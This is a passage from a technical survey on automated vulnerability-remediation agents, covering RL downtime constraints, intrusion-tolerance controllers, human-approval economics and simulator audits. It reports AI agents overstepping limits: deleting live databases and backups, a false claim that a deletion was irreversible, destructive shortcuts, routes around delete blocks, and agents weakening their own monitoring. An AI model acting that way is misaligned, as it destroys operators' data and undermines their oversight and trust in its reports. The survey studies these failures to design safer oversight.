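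A downtime budget works well for a service with a steady flow of moderate flaws, because the agent uses the allowed minutes on the fixes that prevent the most loss. It works less well when threats change. In a month with four times as many serious flaws as usual, an agent with a fixed budget would leave more of them unfixed, whereas one that gives downtime a fixed weight would accept more downtime to fix them.

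An absolute limit on downtime works worst when the budget is used up early. Suppose that a service may be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month, and routine patches have used 40 of them by the end of day six. A flaw then appears with a hazard of 0.005 a day and a possible loss of $2 million, and its patch needs a ten-minute restart. Under the absolute limit, the flaw stays open for the remaining 24 days, with an 11% chance of a successful attack and an expected loss of about $226,000. Patching would exceed the budget by only 6.8 minutes, so the expected loss is more than $33,000 for each minute of excess downtime avoided. The operator could prevent this by letting the agent exceed the budget when the expected loss avoided is above a set amount, say $5,000 per extra minute. The agent could also learn to keep some minutes in reserve, but only if its training includes sudden severe flaws.

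A limit on average downtime can also be too loose. A policy that causes no downtime in 98% of months and 36 hours of it in the other 2% averages 43.2 minutes a month, so it meets the budget. To keep every month within the limit, the agent must track how much of the budget it has used. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this running total to the agent's state and penalises every run that goes over. With an infinite penalty, the agent may use only policies that never exceed the budget. That is too strict for patching. Any restart might reveal a fault that takes four hours to repair, so the agent could comply only by never restarting anything.

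### Limits in a simulated network

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, tested such limits in CAGE Challenge 4, a successor to the CAGE 2 simulation. In Challenge 4, five agents together defend a company network for 500 steps. In each episode, the agents could make at most 50 restores, 20 firewall changes, and 10 restores without a visible alert. Training adjusted a multiplier for each limit, and a separate guard blocked any action that would exceed a limit.

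| Defender | Episodes over the restore budget | Average restores | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 0 | −6,792 |
| Acts at random | 100% | 426 | −5,149 |
| Fixed rules, such as restoring at every malware alert | 100% | 116 | −8,124 |
| Trained without limits | 100% | 355 | −3,979 |
| Trained with limits | 0.3% | 15.5 | −6,992 |

Silva reasonably argues that nobody could deploy a policy that breaks its downtime budget in every episode, however high its reward. But the agents that kept to the budget earned slightly less reward than a defender that did nothing, and they left more than two-thirds of their restores unused. If the restore budget had been the only limit in force, its penalty weight should have fallen towards zero and the agents should have restored more machines. The other two limits may have held the agents back, or the agents may have learned badly.

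None of these defenders was strong. The best hand-written program in the original competition scored about −113, though under somewhat different conditions. So it is hard to tell from Silva's results how much security a competent agent would give up to stay within a budget. Like the CAGE 2 reward, the budget also counts every restore equally, regardless of the machine.

### Putting one goal strictly first

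Under strict priority, which researchers call a lexicographic objective, the agent does as well as it can on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops learning algorithms for such objectives, proves that they converge on the right policies, and uses them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

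Strict priority works well when many actions satisfy the first goal equally. An agent with three days to install a patch may have a dozen quiet hours that all meet the deadline, so it can pick the one that disrupts the fewest users.

A strict priority order works poorly when the first goal can always be improved slightly. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, even a tiny gain in the first goal then outweighs a large gain in the second. An agent that puts security first would close a hospital's records system for a day to lower the chance of an intrusion from 0.350% to 0.349%. One that puts availability first would leave a patient database open to thieves to avoid a one-minute restart, since copying data causes no downtime.

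A designer can soften the rule by treating all results better than a threshold as equally good, for example any chance of intrusion below 0.5% a month. This thresholded priority resembles a constraint, but if no policy can meet the threshold, a constraint rules out every policy, while an agent with a thresholded priority still gets as close as it can.

Such agents are harder to train. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the Bellman equation to work out the value of an action from the value of the situation it leads to, but Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the equation does not apply to these problems. Earlier methods did without it and had no theoretical guarantees, and some failed to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, which they tested on standard benchmark problems.

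Setting the cost of an intrusion to infinity has much the same effect as putting security first. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025; first written in 2010) models a system that is normal, under attack or compromised, with a defender that can wait, fight the attack or reset the system. Kreidl found that even with perfect detection, fighting every attack can cost more in the long run than letting some succeed and resetting afterwards. As the cost of a compromised system rises towards infinity, resetting at the first sign of an attack becomes the best policy, unless resets always work, in which case waiting can still cost less.

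That exception depends on how the model calculates losses. It applies the failure cost only to steps in which a reset has failed and the system stays compromised. If the first reset works, the break-in itself adds no loss. This may be reasonable for a defaced web page, but an intruder who copies a patient database in the first minute has done the damage before any reset.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

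Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. An operator can cap CVaR and have the agent minimise the average loss over all outcomes within that cap.

Suppose that restarting a server now would cost $30,000. Waiting until Sunday carries a 0.1% chance of an intrusion that would cost $20 million, and otherwise costs nothing. The expected loss from waiting is $20,000, so an agent that considers only expected loss will wait. But the intrusion makes up a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the average loss across that 1%, known as the CVaR, is $2 million. If CVaR is capped at $1 million, the agent restarts the server now, which is sensible for a company that could not survive a $20 million loss.

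CVaR depends most on the probabilities that operators know least about. If the chance of intrusion is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the CVaR of waiting is $200,000, which is under the cap. Estimates can easily be wrong by that much. Simulation doesn't help without a very large number of runs, because even at 0.1%, 1,000 simulated waits would include no intrusion about 37% of the time. A cap can also rule out every option. If the patch had its own 0.1% chance of a fault costing $20 million, restarting would break the cap as well.

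Silva also used CVaR to train agents to do better in their worst episodes, without limiting their actions. The agents learned only from the worst tenth of episodes in each batch. In evaluation, their worst tenth averaged −6,509, slightly worse than the −6,226 of similar agents trained on all episodes. This is weak evidence against CVaR because it comes from a single training run of 100 episodes. The agents also made about 430 restores per episode, over eight times the budget. Limiting one kind of loss does not limit another, and only the ordinary reward discouraged restores during training.

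### Recovering machines that may be compromised

An intrusion-tolerant service keeps giving correct answers while an attacker controls part of it. Copies of the service run on several machines, or nodes, and clients accept an answer only when enough nodes agree on it. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) presents TOLERANCE, a system of this kind that decides automatically when to recover a node and when to add one.

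Each node has a controller that can recover the node by replacing its software with a fresh copy. The controller can't directly observe whether the node is compromised, so it calculates the probability, called its belief, from the alerts of an intrusion detection system. If the belief is 5% and the latest alerts are ten times as common on compromised nodes as on healthy ones, the belief rises to about 34%. Hammar and Stadler proved that, under assumptions they consider mild, the best rule is to recover the node whenever the belief reaches a threshold.

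The threshold depends on a weight, η. The controller receives a penalty of 1 for each recovery and η for each step in which it leaves a compromised node alone. If only the next step counts, recovery is worthwhile when η times the believed probability of compromise is more than 1, so with η = 2 the threshold would be 50%. The threshold is lower if recovering now also avoids later penalties. This part of TOLERANCE therefore still uses a fixed weight that someone has to choose.

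Hammar and Stadler combine the weight with a limit. Every node must recover at fixed intervals, regardless of alerts, and the threshold of evidence for recovering it earlier rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches. By the same reasoning, if a server that may be compromised has a maintenance window on Sunday, an agent should require stronger evidence to restart it on Saturday than on Monday.

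A central controller adds nodes, keeping the average number as low as possible while holding availability above a chosen minimum. This makes its task a constrained decision process. The best policy randomly mixes two threshold rules, such as sometimes adding a node when four are healthy and sometimes waiting until only three are. Mixing lets the controller use exactly what the limit allows, which is also why the agent that patched the records server in three months out of four mixed two policies.

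Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on a cluster of 13 servers against ten types of intrusion. The table gives averages over 20 runs for systems that started with three nodes.

| Strategy | Availability | Minutes from compromise to recovery | Share of time spent on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 | 9% |
| Recovery every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 | 6.5% |
| Recovery every 15 minutes, plus a new node when alerts surge | 95% | 5.4 | 5% |
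| Recovery every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 | 4% |
| No recovery | 8% | Never | 0% |

TOLERANCE responded about four to six times as fast as the plain schedules, partly because it recovered nodes more often. The paper rounds this speedup up to an order of magnitude. With six nodes at the start, the 15-minute schedule that also adds nodes reached 99% availability too.

Availability in this test is the share of time in which the number of compromised or crashed nodes stays within what the system can tolerate. It does not measure how many user requests fail. The proofs also assume that nodes fail independently, because they run different software in different places. Ten copies of a hospital database with the same faulty patch would not fail independently. Recovery also does not remove vulnerabilities. Every replacement copy in the test had a known weakness of its own, so a remediation agent would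 still have to install the patch after TOLERANCE evicted an intruder.

Attackers can also exploit the threshold rule by triggering many false alerts, which makes healthy nodes recover repeatedly. Hammar's *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) includes later work with Stadler that treats both decisions as games against an attacker, and the best responses are still thresholds. The work reports that its strategies can ensure any chosen level of availability. That presumably means any level the system can reach, since the 2024 proof assumes that at least one strategy can meet the target.

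### Changing priorities while the agent runs

An operator may want to change the agent's priorities during an incident. If attackers are copying data, for example, confidentiality might matter most for an hour, and then availability again. Mujtaba and colleagues tested a method, test-time policy shaping, for making such changes without retraining the agent.

A trained policy gives each possible action a probability. The method mixes these probabilities with those of a second policy, which favours one chosen goal:

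π(action) = (1 − α) × π_trained(action) + α × π_goal(action)

The second policy scores each action by its immediate effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and gives higher probabilities to actions that score closer to the ideal. The operator sets α between 0 and 1 at run time. At α = 0.5, the agent is in effect equally likely to follow either policy at each step. Setting α therefore doesn't specify how many minutes of downtime an hour of intrusion is worth.

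Mujtaba and colleagues used a version of the CAGE 2 network with three kinds of critical server. The authentication servers count towards confidentiality, integrity and availability, the database servers towards confidentiality and availability, and the web servers towards integrity and availability. The reward used to train the policy did not account for these servers, so training did not encourage the policy to protect them.

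The networks had 16, 31, 46 or 61 machines, including 3 to 12 critical servers. Two attackers wandered through the network, one looking for critical servers and one attacking other targets. Three more knew the layout and went straight for the servers linked to one goal. The defenders had not trained against these three.

Mujtaba and colleagues compared fixed values of α with two alternatives. The first, reward shaping, gives the agent a bonus during training for actions that serve the chosen goal, so each new goal requires training a new agent. The second adapts α, setting it to 1 while a relevant server is under attack and to 0 otherwise.

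The table shows results on the smallest network against the attacker that wandered in search of critical servers. Adherence is the share of steps in which the agent chose an action that serves the goal. Damage runs from 0 to 1 and combines harm to all three goals, with confidentiality weighted at 60%.

| Method | Adherence to confidentiality | Reward | Adherence to availability | Reward | Damage with availability as the goal |
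|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0 | −3,199 | 0 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| Trained policy alone | 0 | −588 | 0 | −588 | 0.61 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.53 | −1,947 | 0.15 |
| α = 1 | 1.00 | −3,648 | 1.00 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping, largest bonus | 0.90 | −723 | 0.89 | −1,146 | 0.01 |
| Adaptive α | 0.52 | −970 | 0.52 | −1,842 | 0.08 |

Raising α reduces the reward more sharply as α approaches 1. For confidentiality, going from 0 to 0.5 lowered the reward by about 400 points, and going from 0.5 to 1 lowered it by another 2,650. At α = 1, the agent neglected the rest of the network so much that it received a lower reward than a defender that only watched.

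Reward shaping did best on the small network, with an average adherence of 0.91 across the three goals, but it failed on larger ones.

| Machines | Shaping, confidentiality | Shaping, integrity | Shaping, availability | α = 1 | Adaptive α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 31 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 46 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 61 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

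Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too weak a signal as the number of possible situations and actions grew. The mixed policies avoid this problem because they don't have to learn the second goal.

Availability was the hardest goal to protect, probably because it depends on all three kinds of server. When the goal was confidentiality or integrity, the adaptive agent cut damage to it to almost nothing within 20 steps, but it protected availability less consistently. The agent also reacts only after an attack has succeeded, which is too late to stop a quick theft. It did not consistently outperform a constant α of 0.5, and on the 46-machine network it earned less reward than the constant setting against all three direct attackers.

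### What the adherence score misses

Adherence is almost certain to be near total at α = 1, because the second policy is designed to choose the actions that the adherence score counts. But adherence is not a good guide to protection. When availability was the goal on the smallest network, reward shaping had lower adherence than α = 1 but about a ninth of the damage. On the largest network, adaptive α and α = 1 both had damage of 0.08, although adherence was 0.52 with adaptive α and 1.00 with α = 1.

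The damage measure also omits service interruptions caused by the defender. It comes from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) and counts a loss of availability only when an attacker disrupts a critical server. Restoring a server interrupts service too, but Cadet and colleagues penalize this only in the agent's reward. Mujtaba and colleagues keep the measure and give the defender availability credit for restoring a compromised server. They mention that removing the malware instead would keep the server online, but their scoring, as described, gives credit for both actions.

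The paper doesn't make clear whether its agents lose points for taking a critical server offline. It defines the restore penalty as one point for restoring "any host or server", but it also removes the critical servers from the reward calculation "entirely". If the exclusion covers restores, an agent could keep the database offline for a whole episode without losing a point on any of the three measures. If it doesn't, the agent loses one point for restoring the database, as it would for any other restore.

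The reported rewards don't settle the question. With availability as the goal on the 61-machine network, the agent at α = 1 averaged −47,764 over 500 steps, or about −96 a step. The published formula could not produce a loss that large even if the attacker held every machine and disrupted operations at every step. The experiments must have used a larger penalty than the formula shows, possibly the one for restores.

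Until someone checks this in the code, the availability results are best read as evidence of how well the agents resist attackers. An operator who wants to use α to protect availability should measure the share of users' requests that succeed, counting every failure regardless of who caused it.

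## Language-model agents: written instructions, permissions and human approval

Many remediation agents are language models directed by written instructions, with no reward function to correct and no α to adjust. The operator also gives the model a set of tools and often a runbook, the written procedure that staff follow for a task such as restarting a database. Tool permissions determine which commands the model can run and on which machines. Where the instructions, runbook and permissions leave a choice open, the model chooses based on its training and what it finds on the machines.

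Only the permissions still restrict the agent when the model doesn't follow its instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files. In 38 of them, the agent ignored an instruction. In 28, the software had lost the instruction when it condensed a long session to save space, so the model could no longer see it. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but that wouldn't help when the instruction has been lost.

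Agents still overstep less when their instructions state what they may touch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, in two versions that differed only in whether the request included such a statement. Claude Code went beyond its job in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Permission settings made an even larger difference. Three products that let agents act freely overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, while one that stops to ask before continuing did so in 0.2% to 4.5%.

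### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose a hospital tells its agent to "fix all critical vulnerabilities without disrupting service". Almost every word leaves something to guess.

| Words | What the agent has to guess |
|---|---|
| Fix | Whether a blocking rule is enough or only a patch counts |
| All | Whether to include test machines, or a supplier's scanner that is in use |
| Critical | Whether a flaw in KEV with a CVSS score of 7.5 qualifies |
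| Without disrupting | Whether a five-minute restart at 3 a.m. is a disruption |
| Service | Whether a standby machine counts while nobody is using it |

The two halves of the instruction also conflict whenever a patch needs a restart and the server has no standby, and the instruction includes no rule for which half takes priority.

Agents tend to guess in such cases instead of asking. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 routine operations jobs, varying how clearly the request stated the action and the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared live system. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Only one version in 32 was fully explicit, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents handle well-written instructions. More worryingly, agents were almost as willing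 to act when a mistake would affect a shared live system as when it would not.

A policy that an engineer can test needs quantities, forbidden actions, a default and a stop condition. For a group of 20 servers that run a hospital's appointment bookings, it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Change only the 20 booking servers. Report flaws on other machines without touching them.
2. Treat a flaw as critical if it is in KEV or if leaving it open has an expected cost above $1,000 a day.
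3. Install the vendor's patch within three days of a KEV listing, or within eight days of release for other critical flaws. Choose the smallest version change that removes the flaw.
4. Restart servers only between 1 and 4 a.m., at most three at a time, and keep at least 99.5% of users' requests succeeding.
5. Never delete data or backups, change monitoring or your own permissions, use a credential issued for another purpose, or skip a failed check.
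6. If no rule covers a case, or two rules conflict, do nothing beyond adding a blocking rule from the approved list, and ask the engineer on call.
7. Stop and call the engineer if two servers fail after a patch, if fewer than 99% of requests succeed, or if the permission system refuses three actions in a row.

The engineer can test the agent by putting a vulnerable server outside the group to see whether the agent touches it, or by supplying a patch that crashes two servers to see whether it starts on another. The forbidden actions and the limit of three refusals resemble defaults in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an automatic check on an agent's actions. The check treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches (separate lines of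 work on the code) from a shared server, because the user may have meant only local copies.

Software should also enforce these rules where possible. In PatchPilot, the patching system described earlier, the language model can edit and test files, but only the ordinary program around it has the credentials to submit changes. Permissions can also be broader than they look. According to AI Engineer, the team once let the model test its patches using the host machine's Docker service, which runs packaged software. Such access can amount to control of the whole host, and the team has since moved away from it.

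### Agents that damaged live systems

The best-known cases involve coding agents, but a remediation agent needs much the same access. Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025) reports that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent's user, Jason Lemkin, said he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible", Dhaka Stream reported.

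Replit's agent told Lemkin that the database deletion was irreversible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers databases, and the company recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. An operator shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what can be undone.

The facts of the Amazon case are less settled. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire notes that the account came from four people familiar with the matter.

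Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second outage affected AWS. A spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. Gizmodo reported that changes by Kiro normally need two people's approval, but that the engineer in this case had broader permissions than usual. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

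The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the Financial Times' sources don't appear to dispute that the permissions were too broad. If the Financial Times' report is right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and its permissions allowed it to.

In 2026 an agent working on a test system for PocketOS, a supplier of car-rental software, reportedly deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Ji and colleagues attribute the deletion to a boundary that the instructions did not enforce. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*).

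Tests of infrastructure repair more closely resemble a remediation agent's work. In *InfraBench* (2026), agents took destructive shortcuts, such as deleting a database's live copies or wiping a machine to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. Reviewers flagged only three destructive file operations in 515 logged trials, but they may not have checked every action.

Nobody knows how often agents cause such damage, because public reports leave out the uneventful jobs. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the harm was at least partly permanent in 40%, and the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. Agents can also weaken the systems meant to catch them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*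 (2026).

### When to ask a person

Asking a person first can prevent a mistake, but the flaw stays open while the agent waits. Let

- q be the chance that the planned action is a mistake,
- E the loss if it is,
- s the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches,
- w the cost of waiting, per day, and
- t the extra delay in days.

If the agent acts at once, the expected loss from a mistake is q × E. If it asks, that falls to q × (1 − s) × E, but the delay costs w × t. The agent should therefore ask when

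q × s × E > w × t

In the earlier worked example, waiting cost $1,000 a day, so waiting eight hours for approval costs about $333. For a flaw under heavy attack, where waiting costs $100,000 a day, the same delay costs about $33,000. Suppose there is a 2% chance that restarting the records server is a mistake that would cost $500,000, and the reviewer would catch half of such mistakes. Asking for approval then saves $5,000 on average, before counting the cost of the delay, so the agent should ask when waiting costs $1,000 a day and act without asking when it costs $100,000 a day.

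The agent can often reduce the cost of asking for approval. If an on-call engineer answers in 15 minutes, the delay costs about $1,000, even when each day of delay costs $100,000. A blocking rule that stops 90% of attacks cuts the cost of an eight-hour wait from $33,000 to $3,300. Either option makes it worthwhile to ask about the restart. If the agent has already chosen Sunday's maintenance window, it can ask on Friday without adding any delay.

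Reversibility affects the answer by changing E, because a mistake that the agent can undo in a minute does little harm. As before, the table is based on an eight-hour wait and a reviewer who catches half of all mistakes.

| Action | Chance of a mistake | Loss if mistaken | Saved by asking | At $1,000 a day | At $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a blocking rule that is easy to remove | 5% | $500 | $12.50 | Act | Act |
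| Restart the records server | 2% | $500,000 | $5,000 | Ask | Act |
| Delete an old database to make room for a patch | 1% | $20 million | $100,000 | Ask | Ask |

The operator should set E after testing whether it can restore each system. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups along with the database. The operator should estimate q, the chance of a mistake, from records of similar actions rather than from the agent's stated confidence, because an agent that wrongly believes a database is a test copy will see no reason to ask for approval.

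### How many mistakes approvers catch

The value of s may be much lower than half. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and approve or refuse its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

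Fatigue explains part of this. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they missed most of them even early on, so sending people fewer requests won't be enough by itself.

Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on systems they cared about. A hospital engineer who gets two requests a week about servers she knows would probably do better than they did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. In its earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the automatic check missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as consent to a drastic action.

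At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking about the records server saves $1,360 instead of $5,000. That still justifies an eight-hour wait at $1,000 a day, though the reviewer's time also costs something. At a catch rate of 5%, asking saves only $500.

Approval requests often show a command but not its effects. For example, Zhong and colleagues note that an ordinary command to build a program can silently run malicious code from one of the program's components. After the November 2026 outages, Amit Shah said that people who approve security patches may have the same problem. A more useful request would list the services that depend on the server, the expected downtime, and the date of the server's last restore from a backup.

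People may also judge plans better than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to run something. This doesn't prove they catch more dangers in plans, since they may just want a different feature. Still, the difference is a good reason to ask an engineer to approve one plan for a night's patching instead of 60 separate commands.

Another approach is to let the agent work on a copy and show people the result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In the other three, the user could still have rejected the changes, though the test doesn't show that users would have noticed anything wrong. This approach would suit a change to a configuration file, but it can't hold back a restart.

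Asking a human to approve more actions can even make the system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests. When the agent asked about all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones went through, compared with 42% when it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires, so the result illustrates the problem but is not evidence about real people. Attackers could also tire reviewers deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work from Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks.

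An operator can check its own records for signs that people are approving requests automatically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether complicated requests take no longer to review than simple ones. It also recommends that approvers should not benefit from the actions they approve, so a manager whose bonus depends on patch deadlines is a poor choice.

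The operator can also measure s directly by occasionally inserting a harmless request that contains an obvious mistake, much as Anthropic's vendor did. If approvers catch 10 of 20 such requests, the true rate is probably between 30% and 70%, which is precise enough for many decisions.

### Approval by action, by class, or by silence

People can set rules for classes of action in advance instead of approving every action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

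| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests for approval | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user sets rules by class | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Rules for classes of action did worst, mainly because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked unrequested actions, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required, because a class such as "delete something" covers both.

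The study is weak evidence of how engineers would behave, because the participants were lay people and nothing real was at stake. Its lesson about "ask" probably still applies to engineers. An operator who marks every kind of change as "ask" is back to approving each action. Firm answers are easier to give for narrower classes of change. For example, an operator can mark "restart a booking server that has a healthy standby" as "allow" and "delete a backup" as "never".

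Software has to enforce the rules for a class of actions based on what the actions do, not on command names. Zhong and colleagues found that agents whose software blocked one way of deleting a file could use another. Removing an agent's permission to delete backups is more reliable than listing every command that might delete one.

With a veto period, the agent announces an action and proceeds unless somebody objects in time. Yan suggests a short countdown of this kind for reversible actions but did not test it. Anthropic's usage data, which the Singapore Consensus cites, indirectly offers some support for the idea. Experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but they also interrupt the agents more often.

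The main weakness of a veto is that silence counts as consent. Suppose the veto window lasts 30 minutes and there is a one in four chance that a competent person reads the announcement in that time. With the figures for the records server, a veto then saves $1,250 on average and approval saves $5,000, before counting the cost of delay. But a 30-minute veto window delays the patch far less than an eight-hour approval, so approval is best when waiting costs less than $12,000 a day and a veto is best between $12,000 and $60,000. Above $60,000, the agent should restart the server at once.

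If nobody responds, as may happen at 3 a.m., an action that requires approval doesn't happen and the flaw stays open, while an action subject to veto goes ahead. A hospital could therefore let its agent add approved blocking rules freely, use a veto for restarting servers that have a standby, and require approval for restarting servers without one. It should not rely on a veto for actions that could destroy data, however urgent the flaw.

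## Auditing a remediation policy before deployment

Before an agent gets authority over live systems, its operator can test the policy in a simulator, on past records, on invented cases, against forged alerts, and alongside the staff who do the job now. These tests check when and where the agent would install a patch, while the patch benchmarks described earlier check whether the patch works.

### Simulated attacks

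A simulator takes a model of the network, an attacker and a patching policy, and estimates how often the attacker succeeds. Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, describe an open-source one that compares patching strategies over a simulated year. Real CVEs appear on their publication dates. The defender scans for them once a week, then patches one flaw at a time. Each patch takes

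days = baseline × staffing × type × spread

The time needed to fix a flaw is a baseline of one day multiplied by three factors. The staffing factor is 0.5 for a well-resourced team, 1 for a regular one and 1.5 for a stretched one. The type factor is 1 for an application and 2 for an operating system, and the spread factor is 0.3 times the number of affected machines. A regular team therefore needs 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 days to fix an operating-system flaw on ten machines.

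The tests used networks of 100 machines and two attackers modelled on real hacking groups. One, based on APT41, tried to steal or destroy data, and the other, based on APT28, tried to shut databases down. An attack succeeded if it hit at least three database machines. The table gives the attackers' success rates over 100 simulated years on one of the two network layouts.

| Patch first | APT41, regular team | APT41, strong team | APT28, regular team | APT28, strong team | Mean days to patch (APT41, regular team) |
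|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | n/a |
| Flaws on the most important machines | 30% | 3% | 94% | 81% | 10 |
| Flaws with the highest CVSS scores | 100% | 83% | 99% | 94% | 7 |
| Flaws on the best-connected machines | 100% | 92% | 100% | 99% | 7 |

Patching the most important machines first worked far better against data theft, even though it lengthened the mean time to patch, so an operator that judged these policies by that measure would have chosen the wrong one. No policy did much against the APT28 attacker, which needed only one kind of action on each database.

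Part of the advantage comes from the experiment's design. The attackers' reward for each action was multiplied by the importance of the machine, so they targeted the machines the best policy already focused on. Della Penna and colleagues reasonably defend this as realistic for attackers with a definite goal, but an operator that mislabels its important machines will not get the same benefit. The attackers also learned on an undefended network, so they could not adapt to any of the policies.

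The cost model's main omission for a remediation agent is downtime. It counts days of staff work but not lost service or patch faults, so a policy that restarts every database at noon scores the same as one that waits until 3 a.m. An operator could add the expected lost minutes to each patch, D + p × R, where D is the planned downtime, p is the probability of a fault, and R is the recovery time, and report the total beside the attacker's success rate.

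### Why results change on a real network

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between a simulator and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers the machines, users and attackers that the simulator imitates badly. The modelling gap covers how the designer turns the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. For instance, a simulator may show the agent which machines an intruder controls. No monitoring tool can do that reliably, so an agent that depends on this information will fail on a real network even if the simulated machines are perfect copies.

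*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that simulators also tend to leave out slow logins, commands that only partly succeed, and services that depend on one another. It cites an early test of CybORG, the simulator behind CAGE 2, in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching emulator, a network of virtual machines running real software. The paper's own agent learns directly on an emulated network, so it doesn't need to transfer from a simulator. It trained in three days, and its losses were about half those of two standard methods, but the network had eight machines and the attackers followed scripts.

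A larger test shows how much ordinary work can change the result. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them on 37 virtual machines during two-hour attacks. Defenders could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. Each defender's loss combined the harm from machines the attacker controlled with the availability lost to the defender's own actions. The "guided" attacker took the fastest route to a payroll server, while the "exploratory" attacker moved more widely through the network.

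| Defender | Guided attacker, no users | Guided attacker, with users | Exploratory attacker, with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

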